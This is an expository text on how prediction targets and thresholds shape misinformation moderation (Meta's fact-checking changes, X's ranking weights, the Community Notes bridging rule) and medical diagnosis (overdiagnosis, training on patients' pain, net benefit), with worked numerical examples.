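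Measures that target news sources can change what people read, at least for a while. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of browsing by 1.3 million Americans around the 2020 presidential election. When Facebook adjusted its ranking that November to favour better news sources, daily visits to low-quality publishers fell, but their monthly traffic hardly changed.

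Facebook's model combined the two kinds of information, using a page's record as one input to predict the verdict on a particular post. This is a better use of source labels than treating them as the truth about each post, because a bad record is a reason to check a post but doesn't establish that it is false.

### Who bears each mistake

A wrong prediction about a post can affect several groups at once, whereas a wrong prediction about a pupil in the Wisconsin schools mainly affects that pupil. Neumann and colleagues identify four such groups, building on the work of the information scientist Kay Mathiesen.

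| Group | When the system misses a false post | When the system flags a true post |
|---|---|---|
| People who post | Little direct harm | They lose credibility and part of their audience |
| People written about | Their reputation or safety suffers | They can lose a fair account of themselves, especially if they wrote it |
| People who read | They may believe the claim and act on it | They lose legitimate information |
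| People who supply evidence | The system may have ignored their warnings | The system may have discounted what they knew |

Neumann and colleagues link each group to a different kind of injustice. Posters can lose the chance to take part in public discussion, and the people they write about can lose fair recognition. Some readers can get less good information than others. People who supply evidence, such as users who report posts, can stop being taken seriously as sources of knowledge.

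Misinformation can do extreme harm to the people it describes. In India, rumours on WhatsApp convinced local people that certain individuals were dangerous, and a mob murdered them. False positives do the most harm to people who post about themselves. Researchers have found that some hate-speech detectors wrongly flagged statements such as "I am gay", and that others disproportionately flagged tweets in African American English.

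A flagging policy can help members of a political group as posters while harming them as readers. After conservatives complained that Facebook's misinformation labels were biased, the company reportedly loosened its standards for some content. This protected conservative posters from being wrongly flagged, but it also exposed conservative readers to more misinformation.

Small differences at each stage can compound. Suppose each of the three stages correctly handles 90 percent of the false posts that reach it when they are aimed at a majority group, and 80 percent when they are aimed at a minority group. The whole pipeline then catches 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of the false posts aimed at the majority group and 51 percent of those aimed at the minority group. The overall gap is 22 percentage points, but a team that audits only its verdict model would find only 10 of those points.

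Neumann and colleagues suggest comparing false negative and false positive rates across groups, but a platform often doesn't know who belongs to which group. Guessing can cause harm, for example by misgendering a transgender person. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, so it suggests where to look for these harms but doesn't measure how common they are on any platform.

### When most posts are true

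Even when a model has low error rates, most of the posts it flags can be true, because true posts are so much more common than false ones. Suppose 10,000 of one million posts, or 1 percent, are false. A model that catches 90 percent of the false posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones makes 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 15 percent.

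Developers can raise the confidence threshold for flagging a post. The second column of the table shows the results if the stricter model catches half of the false posts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the true ones.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False posts caught | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| False posts missed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| True posts flagged | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 15% | 50% |

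Precision more than triples, but the model misses five times as many false posts. If a company published only its precision, the change would look like a clear improvement.

Another way to raise precision is to run the model on fewer posts. If a check-worthiness stage could narrow the million posts to 50,000 without losing any false ones, the original model would make 9,000 correct flags and 2,000 wrong ones, for a precision of 82 percent. Real systems will do worse, because the first stage will lose some false posts and the true posts that remain will be the ones that most resemble misinformation.

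### Labels, demotions and removals

Whether 15 percent precision is tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged post. A platform can add a warning *label*, *demote* the post so that fewer people see it, or *remove* it. Stronger actions avert more harm if the post is false but do more harm if it is true. If an action averts harm B when the post is false and does harm C when it is true, taking it is better than doing nothing when the probability that the post is false exceeds a threshold of C / (C + B). The values in this table are invented.

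| Action | Harm averted if the post is false | Harm done if the post is true | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the next milder action above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 4 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Demote | 9 | 6 | 40% | 50% |
| Remove | 10 | 40 | 80% | 97% |

The platform should use the last column if it can choose between all three options. Compared with demoting a post, removing it averts only one more unit of harm if the post is false, but does 34 more units of harm if it is true. Removal is therefore worthwhile only when the probability that the post is false is above 34/35, or about 97 percent.

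With these values, labeling every post that the original model flagged would avert 36,000 units of harm and cause 49,500. Labeling every post that the stricter model flagged would avert 20,000 and cause 4,950. A platform could also keep the original model and use its flags only to choose posts for human review.

The thresholds fall when a post is more dangerous. If a false post could get somebody killed, each action might avert ten times as much harm, and the threshold above which removal beats demotion would fall to 77 percent. Meta's rules draw a similar distinction. *Community Notes PAO* (2026) says that the company removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes.

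In practice, removal seems to be the exception. *From moderation to chaos* (Cazzamatta, 2026) examined 2,053 debunking articles by 16 of Meta's fact-checking partners in eight European and Latin American countries. Most of the false content stayed online, with or without a label. About 30 percent had disappeared, but it is unclear whether Facebook or the people who posted it had deleted it.

Labels aren't always mild, though. Meta said in 2020 that 95 percent of people who saw its misinformation warnings chose not to view the post behind them. A wrong warning could therefore hurt a truthful poster nearly as much as a demotion. Such mistakes also add up quickly, since Meta put warnings on more than 9.2 million items in Australia alone in 2023, according to QUT, an Australian university.

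### Ranking claims by likely harm

Fact-checkers can't check everything, so someone has to decide what they check first. A system that ranks claims by how likely they are to be false can waste their time on claims that do little harm. Sehat and colleagues contrast a hoax about a celebrity's death with a false claim that some toxic seeds give immunity to COVID-19. Suppose a model gives the hoax a 95 percent chance of being false and the seed claim a 40 percent chance, but the seed claim would do 50 times as much harm. Ranking by probability alone puts the hoax first. If the hoax's harm is set at 1, multiplying probability by harm gives 0.95 for the hoax and 20 for the seed claim, so fact-checkers should check the seed claim first.

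Sehat and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers in 15 countries to find out how they choose which claims to check. All of them gave priority to claims that could lead to physical harm, such as rumours that provoke attacks or false advice about vaccines. Many also mentioned harm to society, especially from claims about elections, but treated it as less urgent. The fact-checkers usually decided case by case, using their own judgment and talking to colleagues.

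Fact-checkers' answers also depended on where they worked. Those in places with a lot of false health advice worried about topics on which the public lacked information. Those in places with more religious or political conflict thought this lack of information mattered little. One Indian fact-checker said a simple rumour about child kidnapping had caused several deaths. A platform that applied one set of harm ratings worldwide would badly misjudge the harm in some countries.

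The researchers turned these findings, along with earlier studies and workshops, into a questionnaire called FABLE. It covers five things:

- *Fragmentation*: whether the claim could divide a society
- *Actionability*: whether it could lead people to act
- *Believability*: whether its audience is likely to accept it
- *Likelihood of spread*: how far it may travel
- *Exploitativeness*: whether it takes advantage of people who are vulnerable

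Four more fact-checkers commented on a draft of the questionnaire. Their comments help show whether the questions make sense to the people who would use them, but can't show whether using the questionnaire prevents more harm. The interviews were also in English, and 18 of the 23 participants worked for large organisations, so small teams with the least time to spare had little input.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster have since applied a harm model to AI-generated material. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* (2026) analyses 112 false or misleading items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including fabricated audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots. The analysts judged that 94 items created a substantively false or misleading understanding, but that only 46 of the 112 had a substantive potential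 to cause or contribute to a specific harm. A system that flagged substantively false or misleading items would therefore flag about twice as many of these as one that flagged items likely to contribute to a specific harm.

Full Fact sorts the possible harms into eight fields:

- serious unrest or vigilante violence
- abuse bad enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
- financial loss from scams
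- damage to health
- the public's dealings with the police and courts
- attitudes that affect climate policy
- belief in dangerous conspiracy theories
- wider social and political attitudes

One item can have several outcomes. The analysts identified 58 outcomes. Of these, 39 could affect a large part of society or all of it, and one concerned a specific individual, so much of the risk is societal harm.

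These judgments concern potential harm and don't measure whether any harm occurred. The 112 items aren't a representative sample, so the proportions could be quite different across everything British users see. Full Fact argues that the less harmful items still matter because each one gives people another reason to distrust what they read.

A platform should use likely harm to decide which posts to check first, and the fact-checker's verdict to decide whether to act on them. A true report of police violence could score highly on several of FABLE's dimensions, because it can divide a society, spread quickly and lead people to act. Sending the report to a fact-checker does little damage, but demoting it because of its score would suppress accurate news.

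### Meta's change of objective

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking partnerships in the United States with Community Notes, in which volunteers add context to posts. It also narrowed its automated filters for all kinds of rule-breaking. The filters would still look for illegal content and the most serious violations, but Meta would rely more on users' reports for lesser ones and require more confidence before removing anything. Platformer, citing an internal document, reported that Meta also told its ranking teams to stop demoting misinformation.

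The company's main reason was the harm done by false positives. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when the company was removing millions of items a day. Christian Daily's *Meta to remove 'biased' fact-checking with new user-based moderation system* reports that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" and admitted that the change would probably let through more "bad stuff". In terms of the threshold formula, Meta decided to give false positives more weight relative to false negatives. Zuckerberg also said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased, which is an objection to the labels, not the threshold.

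Indicator, a publication about digital deception, notes that Zuckerberg gave no evidence of this bias. Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, replied that fact-checkers had never removed or censored posts. That is true, but Meta reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false, so a mistaken rating did reduce the poster's audience. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected to the process. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* says Meta announced the changes "hastily" and published nothing about any earlier assessment of their effects on human rights.

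Another objection is that the old system worked. According to Platformer, Meta's own analyses had found that its models could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90 percent. Indicator describes outside evidence from a working paper led by researchers at Sciences Po in Paris. One of the researchers collected data on 944 false narratives while working as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP for 18 months from December 2021. The narratives AFP checked went on to reach fewer people on Facebook than similar ones it left unchecked. Part of the reduction may have come from users' own behaviour instead of Meta's demotions. The comparison is also imperfect because AFP left some claims unchecked for lack of clear evidence, and those claims might have spread differently anyway.

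Meta says it halved enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes much less will make fewer mistakes whether or not its judgment improves. Precision is a better measure of judgment, and it may have improved too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide precision of more than 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91 and 92 percent by mid-2026. But precision can also rise because a company misses more of what it should catch, as in the base-rate example.

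To judge that, outsiders need to know how much harmful content remains. Meta estimates the *prevalence* of several kinds, meaning their share of what people view. It reports little change for most kinds, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The new policy can't be blamed for the whole rise. Meta attributes the latest increase to world events, and its 2025 changes to reviewers' training affected how they labeled the samples behind these estimates.

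None of these headline figures measures misinformation. It has also been harder for outsiders to measure since August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that researchers used to see which posts were most popular. The best available evidence is about coverage. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3 percent carried a corrective note, and those without one included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts on a given day as it did under the fact-checking programme. These statements can both be true because the labels are now on different posts. Neither figure measures how much harm the labels prevent.

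The change may also reduce the supply of labels for other systems. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on how volunteer notes depend on professional fact-checking, cites a survey in which 30 percent of fact-checking organisations expected to produce less because of Meta's decision and 8 percent thought they might close. With fewer fact-checks, developers would have fewer verdicts to train models on, and those models would have less evidence to retrieve.

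Outside the United States, Meta has renewed many of its fact-checking contracts to the end of 2026, often at lower rates. In September it began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta gave no date for the switch. The Oversight Board urged Meta to keep the fact-checkers, partly because the volunteers who write notes often rely on the fact-checkers' work.

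## Misinformation on platforms: ranking posts and showing notes

Fact-checkers and detection models judge whether a post is false, but how many people see it depends mostly on objectives that have no term for truth. A platform's ranking score estimates how people will react to a post. Community Notes, which also affect how many people see a post, are shown when volunteers who usually disagree find them helpful.

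### How X scores a post

In March 2023, Twitter, now called X, published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. When someone opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the person follows, and a simple model narrows them down. A neural network then estimates how likely the person is to reply to each remaining post, repost it, like it and so on. The last step combines these estimates into one score:

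S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ is the weight X gives that reaction. The 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", also had a high weight, so people could improve their feeds by rejecting posts.

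In X's ranking score, one percentage point of reply probability counts as much as 27 points of like probability. Whatever weights X sets, enough predicted likes and reposts can make up for a lack of predicted replies, which Li and Gao (2026) call "engagement fungibility" in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. They argue that this helps unreliable sources, because a like takes one click while a reply takes some reading and writing. They studied 40 million posts about the 2024 American election and compared posts with the same total engagement. On average, replies made up 33 percent of the replies, reposts and quotes for posts linking to low-credibility sites, and 46 percent for posts linking to mainstream news.

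The invented example in the table shows the exchange at work. The last two rows apply a repair that Li and Gao propose.

| | Post that people discuss | Post that people react to |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of a repost | 20% | 55% |
| Chance of a like | 30% | 70% |
| Points from replies | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| Points from reposts and likes | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| X's score | 1.70 | 1.71 |
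| Multiplier from the threshold | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Score with the threshold | 1.45 | 0.48 |

Under X's formula, the second post ranks slightly higher despite its lower chance of a reply. The repair multiplies each score by

1 / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/s))

where R is the number of points from replies and quotes, θ is a threshold and s controls how sharply the multiplier changes around it. The table uses θ = 1 and s = 0.2. A post well above the threshold keeps nearly all of its score, while a post well below it loses most of its score however many likes the system predicts.

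### Changing the weights or changing the formula

A platform could more easily change the weights. To test this, Li and Gao trained their own version of X's ranking network on the election posts. They took 2,500 posts linking to low-credibility sites and 2,500 linking to mainstream news, and simulated how much exposure each would get under different scoring rules.

They define the credibility gap as the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts. The gap was already negative because high-credibility posts got more exposure, and it "widens" when low-credibility posts gain exposure relative to high-credibility ones. It widened under 74.3 percent of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, probably because the 2023 weights favoured replies so heavily that most alternatives gave more weight to one-click reactions.

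The most effective set of weights achieved about three-quarters of the threshold's improvement, but it ranked posts on predicted quotes alone, which would produce a very different feed. The best set that kept the order of posts close to X's achieved under a quarter. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5 and set the value of a quote at 5 too. The new weights made no significant difference to the gap in the simulation.

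The threshold reduced low-credibility posts' share of total exposure by about 5 percent at θ = 1 and 8 percent at θ = 2, and mainstream posts gained that share. The top tenth of posts stayed the same, and predicted engagement per view rose, so a platform might not lose money by adopting the threshold. These effects are modest, and the threshold is imprecise. It cut scores by more than half for 63 percent of low-credibility posts, but also for 47 percent of high-credibility posts.

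One result does not fit Li and Gao's explanation well. Setting the weights for likes and reposts to zero stopped these one-click reactions from making up for a lack of replies, but it achieved only 6.9 percent of the threshold's improvement. Much of the threshold's effect may therefore come from how steeply it penalises posts with few predicted replies, and less from preventing this substitution. However, Li and Gao found that a similar threshold on likes and reposts worked less well, which suggests that the kind of engagement matters too.

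### What the simulation leaves open

Nobody has tried the threshold on a live platform. X's network uses several thousand facts about users and posts, while Li and Gao's used 18. Their simulated users never change their behaviour, but real people who want an audience would learn to write posts that draw replies. Insults count as replies just as considered answers do, and Facebook took a similar risk in 2018 when it gave comments more weight.

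Another limit is that Li and Gao labeled posts by the sites they linked to, not by their claims, and only 2.2 percent of the posts in their data had a label. To check individual claims, they had a language model rate 400 posts, and the threshold demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. They found the same pattern in 851 posts with Community Notes. These posts depended less on one-click reactions than similar posts without notes. The threshold therefore demotes posts with a pattern of engagement that is more common among unreliable sources, and Li and Gao do not present it as a misinformation detector.

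They got the ranking to demote misleading posts by adding a text classifier with a small weight, which preserved most of the original effect. But the classifier has to predict whether posts are true, so good labels are again needed and hard to find. They trained theirs on only the 400 posts that the language model had rated.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

A high engagement score can also be a poor guide to what people want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all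 the posts in random order.

The ranked posts expressed more anger than the chronological posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts. They liked the ranked posts very slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

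This audit measured divisiveness, not falsehood, but it is relevant to Li and Gao's proposal. Twitter published its weights only weeks later. If those weights were already in use, a formula that counted one reply as much as 27 likes was amplifying anger, and a threshold on replies might not reduce that effect.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about 20 posts for each person by whether that person had said they wanted to see more like them. The re-ranked feed contained less anger and hostility. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built this way could leave people more comfortable and insulated. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by ranking the less hostile one higher, hostility fell without this side effect. Because both versions drew on only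 about 20 posts per person, half of them picked for engagement, it is hard to know how either would work on a real platform.

The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than the average Twitter user. They reported their feelings right after reading each post. These feelings may fade, since experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation.

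### How a note gets published

Community Notes ranks notes instead of posts, using volunteers' ratings of whether each note is helpful. Twitter launched the programme in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, it displayed a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favourable, which let a determined group publish notes that only its own side liked. In early 2022, it switched to a bridging rule, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. The system predicts each rating as

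rating = baseline + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater position × note position)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The baseline reflects how readily people generally give favourable ratings, and leniency reflects how readily one rater does. Positions lie on a single line, and the system has no labels for who is on the left or the right. It looks for the positions and other values that best reproduce the ratings it has, so people who rate the same notes similarly end up close together. The product of the two positions is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

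The system displays a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and marks it as not helpful if the score is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings. The table compares two notes with 20 ratings each. To keep the arithmetic simple, the baseline is 0.5, every rater has a leniency of 0, and each rater's position is either +1 or −1.

| | One-sided note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 who find it helpful | 19 of 19 | 10 of 10 |
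| Raters at −1 who find it helpful | 0 of 1 | 9 of 10 |
| Favourable ratings | 95% | 95% |
| Estimated note position | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Estimated note helpfulness | 0 | 0.45 |
| Old rule (84% favourable) | Displayed | Displayed |
| Bridging rule (0.40) | Not displayed | Displayed |

For the one-sided note, the model predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 from its supporters and 0.5 + 0 − 1 × 0.5 = 0 from its opponent. The note's position fully explains these ratings, so its estimated helpfulness is 0. For the bridging note, position explains very little, so the model has to attribute the approval to helpfulness.

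If all 20 raters were at +1 and all approved, the ratings alone could not determine the note's helpfulness, because any helpfulness and position that add up to 0.5 would fit. Twitter's engineers made the model favor position by penalizing large values of helpfulness five times as heavily as large values of position (0.15 against 0.03). The model therefore attributes most of the approval to position and gives this note a helpfulness of about 0.08, well short of 0.40. Wojcik and colleagues wanted few bad notes to appear, even if that meant missing good ones, because they saw poor notes as a risk to the community and the company's reputation.

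The current system has additional conditions, including a minimum surplus of helpful ratings and a limit on how far a note's position can be from the centre (Andreou and Sirivianos, *Two Fault Lines*, 2026). X also runs separate models for some topics and groups of users, but each model still places people on a single line.

### What changed under the bridging rule

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, examined whether the new rule changed how volunteers behave by comparing the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. They linked contributors in a network when one had clearly tended to approve or disapprove of the other's notes. They then measured *alignment*, which is 1 if contributors split perfectly into two opposing camps and 0 if they are no more divided than chance would produce. Alignment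 fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative links rose from 0.32 to 0.39, so contributors disapproved of one another more often but were less divided into two fixed camps.

Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra negativity may come from how volunteers earn their standing. *Community Notes* explains that newcomers can only rate notes until they have helped five notes reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful. Marking a note down for an obvious flaw takes less work than checking its sources, so it may be a quicker way to qualify.

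It is less clear that the notes got better. Bertani and colleagues picked 80 notes at random from each period and had ten outsiders judge each one. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.155). The sample also included notes that the system never displayed, so the comparison reflects what contributors wrote more than which notes the rule selected. The number of people rating notes roughly doubled between the two periods, and Bertani and colleagues say they cannot prove the rule caused the changes. But the fall in alignment and the rise in negative links persisted among contributors active throughout.

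### Why most notes never appear

Only about 13 percent of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one. Some proposed notes are not good enough to show, but research published in 2026 also points to other causes.

People may disagree along more than one dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 213 million ratings, giving each rater and note a position on two dimensions instead of one. Adding the second dimension clearly improved predictions of ratings held out from fitting, and adding a third made almost no difference. The first dimension looks like left versus right. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second as trust in institutions because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest along it, but no survey of the raters confirms this interpretation.

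They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5 percent of those nearest the centre of the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. A note on vaccines might win over people on the left and right who trust health agencies, but still fail because people who distrust those agencies reject it. Adding a second line would not by itself get such notes published, because their helpfulness was also low in the two-position model. X would have to decide whether agreement across one divide is enough, and requiring it across both would block even more notes.

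Some notes attract too few ratings to be published. X published 7.8 percent of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9 percent of all notes, but the difference disappeared once Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after this adjustment.

The ratings also come disproportionately from a small group. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that a fifth of raters had supplied about 80 percent of 184 million ratings, and that the most active tenth were the most politically divided. When they reran X's published algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes on display (about 3 percent) lost their helpful status. Removing any large block of ratings would have some effect like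 this, because notes just above the threshold need all the support they have, but ten people still have a great deal of influence over a system meant to represent broad agreement.

An organised group can try to exploit this. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note on one of its owner's posts. The note had become visible within about three hours and lost its helpful status after about a day. The timing suggests that the subscribers were responsible but doesn't prove it.

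Volunteers may also avoid rating notes on posts that are hard to fact-check. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, asked survey participants how hard it would be to fact-check each of 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note. A note was displayed on 9.3 percent of the posts judged easiest to check and on 5.0 percent of those judged hardest. Volunteers wrote just as many notes for the hard posts, but those notes received fewer ratings. They did not receive more unfavourable ratings, so raters seem to have skipped them instead of disagreeing.

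The hard posts were also more believable, which makes the gap more worrying. Only 4.6 percent of posts that were both hard to check and plausible had a displayed note. The evidence is limited because just two participants judged each post, and they often disagreed about its difficulty. Notes on hard posts also cited slightly fewer sources, so some may not have been displayed because they were weaker. Wack and colleagues used a language model to check whether the hard posts were simply more likely to be true, and found no significant evidence that they were.

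### What a displayed note achieves

There is good evidence that notes work when they do appear. In an experiment reported by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter randomly assigned some users to see notes and others to see the same posts without them. Those who saw the notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the posts. In a separate survey, people who saw a note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Wojcik and colleagues worked for Twitter, but outside research also suggests that notes work. A 2025 study by Slaughter and co-authors, cited by Wack and colleagues, estimated that a note cut later reposts by 46 percent and likes by 44 percent, compared with what would have happened without it.

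Notes can only reduce the reposts made after they appear, and they often appear after much of the sharing is over. Bertani and colleagues report that displayed notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. In the Slaughter study, notes added within 12 hours cut later reposts by about half, while those added after 47 hours made little difference.

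A rough calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose 1,000 posts have a proposed note, each would get 100 reposts in total, and half of the remaining reposts happen every six hours. About 130 of the posts will display a note. If each note arrives after 26 hours, only about five reposts per post are still to come, and cutting those by 46 percent prevents about 300 of the 100,000 total reposts. If the notes arrived after six hours, they would prevent about 3,000. Doubling the number of posts that display a note, with the same 26-hour delay, would prevent only about 600.

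The true effect is probably larger than the first figure, because some notes appear much sooner than average and produce most of the benefit. People are also more likely to delete a post once it has a note. But a rule that waits for agreement among people who usually disagree can't easily show notes quickly. X could lower the 0.40 threshold to show notes earlier, though it would then show more notes that only one side finds helpful.

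## Medical diagnosis: from accurate predictions to better outcomes

Hospitals can follow patients for years and compare treatments in randomised trials, whereas a social media platform rarely finds out what happened to the people who believed a false post. Even so, developers usually judge a diagnostic model by how often it gives the right answer, and its accuracy can improve without any patient living longer or feeling better.

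### Four possible targets

A team building a model to read breast scans can choose from at least four targets. Each successive target is closer to the purpose of screening but harder to record.

| Target | Example in breast screening | What the records lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a doctor's reading | A radiologist called the scan suspicious | Cancers the radiologist overlooked |
| Confirmed disease | A biopsy found cancer | Results for women who had no biopsy |
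| Disease that would cause harm if untreated | The cancer would have spread | What would have happened to treated women without treatment |
| Benefit from treatment | Treatment would give the woman a longer or better life | Her outcome under the choice she did not make |

The easiest way to train a diagnostic model is to have it match radiologists' readings, because hospitals hold millions of scans with reports attached. But the model then learns the radiologists' mistakes along with their skill. Training on confirmed diagnoses avoids some of these mistakes, but doctors only take a biopsy when something looks wrong, so a cancer that nobody suspected stays in the records as a healthy scan unless it is found later.

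The third and fourth targets both depend on a counterfactual. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe how it would have developed. An aggressive cancer that no available treatment slows down meets the third target but not the fourth, because finding it early means the patient knows about it for longer but doesn't live longer.

### Overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* is the diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. For example, some cancers grow so slowly that the person dies of something else first. Unlike a patient with a false positive, an overdiagnosed patient does have the disease, but treating it can only do harm.

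After the South Korean government began a national screening programme in 1999, many clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the thyroid gland as a cheap extra. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, but the death rate from the disease had hardly changed. Nearly all the patients were treated. About two-thirds had the whole gland removed, so they need hormone tablets for life. Roughly one in ten surgical patients developed a disorder of calcium control, and one in fifty had a paralysed vocal cord.

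A team that stopped at the second target would have called this a success. A model trained on confirmed thyroid cancers would learn to find more of them, and every harmless tumour it found would count as correct. Better image analysis can make the problem worse by finding smaller and fainter tumours, which are often the least likely to do damage.

Adewole Adamson and Welch made a related argument about skin cancer in 2019. Pathologists diagnose melanoma by how cells look under a microscope, and they often disagree about early cases. A model trained on their diagnoses learns to predict what pathologists call cancer, but the diagnoses don't show which of those spots would have spread. Adamson and Welch suggested adding a third label for samples on which experts disagree, so that doctors could consider watching these patients instead of treating them immediately.

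Overdiagnosis is easier to detect in a population than in an individual patient. If screening finds many more early cancers but the numbers of late cancers and deaths do not fall, many of the extra early cancers were probably harmless. To predict whether an individual patient's cancer is dangerous, a team can use proxies such as tumour grade, or data from patients who chose monitoring over treatment. Those patients were mostly low-risk already, so a model based on their data may not apply to other patients.

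### Training on patients' pain

Sometimes a team can use the patient's own report instead of the doctor's reading, as Emma Pierson and her co-authors did with their knee X-ray model. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that Jonas Kellgren and John Lawrence published in Britain in 1957. Black patients in the United States tend to report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the grade doesn't reflect.

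Pierson and her co-authors tested this in 2021 with X-rays and pain questionnaires from more than 4,000 people who had knee arthritis or were at risk of it. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 16). Scores from their neural network, which was trained on patients' reported pain, accounted for 43 percent. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

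A network trained on the grades could have matched the radiologists perfectly, and its developers would have reported excellent accuracy, but it would still have left about nine-tenths of the gap unexplained. The choice of training target also matters for treatment, because surgeons consider the severity of arthritis when deciding who should have a knee replacement.

Pain is close to the third target, since it is the harm that patients want to avoid. But it is imperfect, because two people with the same damage can report different amounts of pain, and more than half the gap remains unexplained. The study also does not reach the fourth target, which would require a trial to test whether surgery relieves the pain that the network detects and radiologists miss.

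### Comparing models by net benefit

Whichever target a team chooses, it needs a way to compare models that reflects the harm of each kind of mistake. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed one in 2006, in *Decision curve analysis*. For n patients, of whom a model correctly flags TP and wrongly flags FP,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the lowest risk at which a patient and doctor would choose to act. The fraction t/(1 − t), the ratio of harms from the threshold formula, converts false alarms into the same unit as correct alarms. At t = 5 percent, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy.

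The table compares two imaginary models on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. Each model gives a simple yes or no.

| | Model A | Model B | Biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| Unneeded biopsies | 300 | 100 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 87% | 10% |
| Net benefit at t = 5% | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.053 |
| Net benefit at t = 20% | 0.015 | 0.045 | −0.125 |

Giving nobody a biopsy has a net benefit of zero, so model A's net benefit of 0.074 is equivalent to finding 74 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unneeded biopsies. Model B is more accurate, but model A is better for people who would accept a biopsy at a 5 percent risk of cancer. Model A finds 20 more cancers than model B but leads to 200 more unneeded biopsies, so it is the better choice whenever a missed cancer is more than ten times as bad as an unneeded biopsy.

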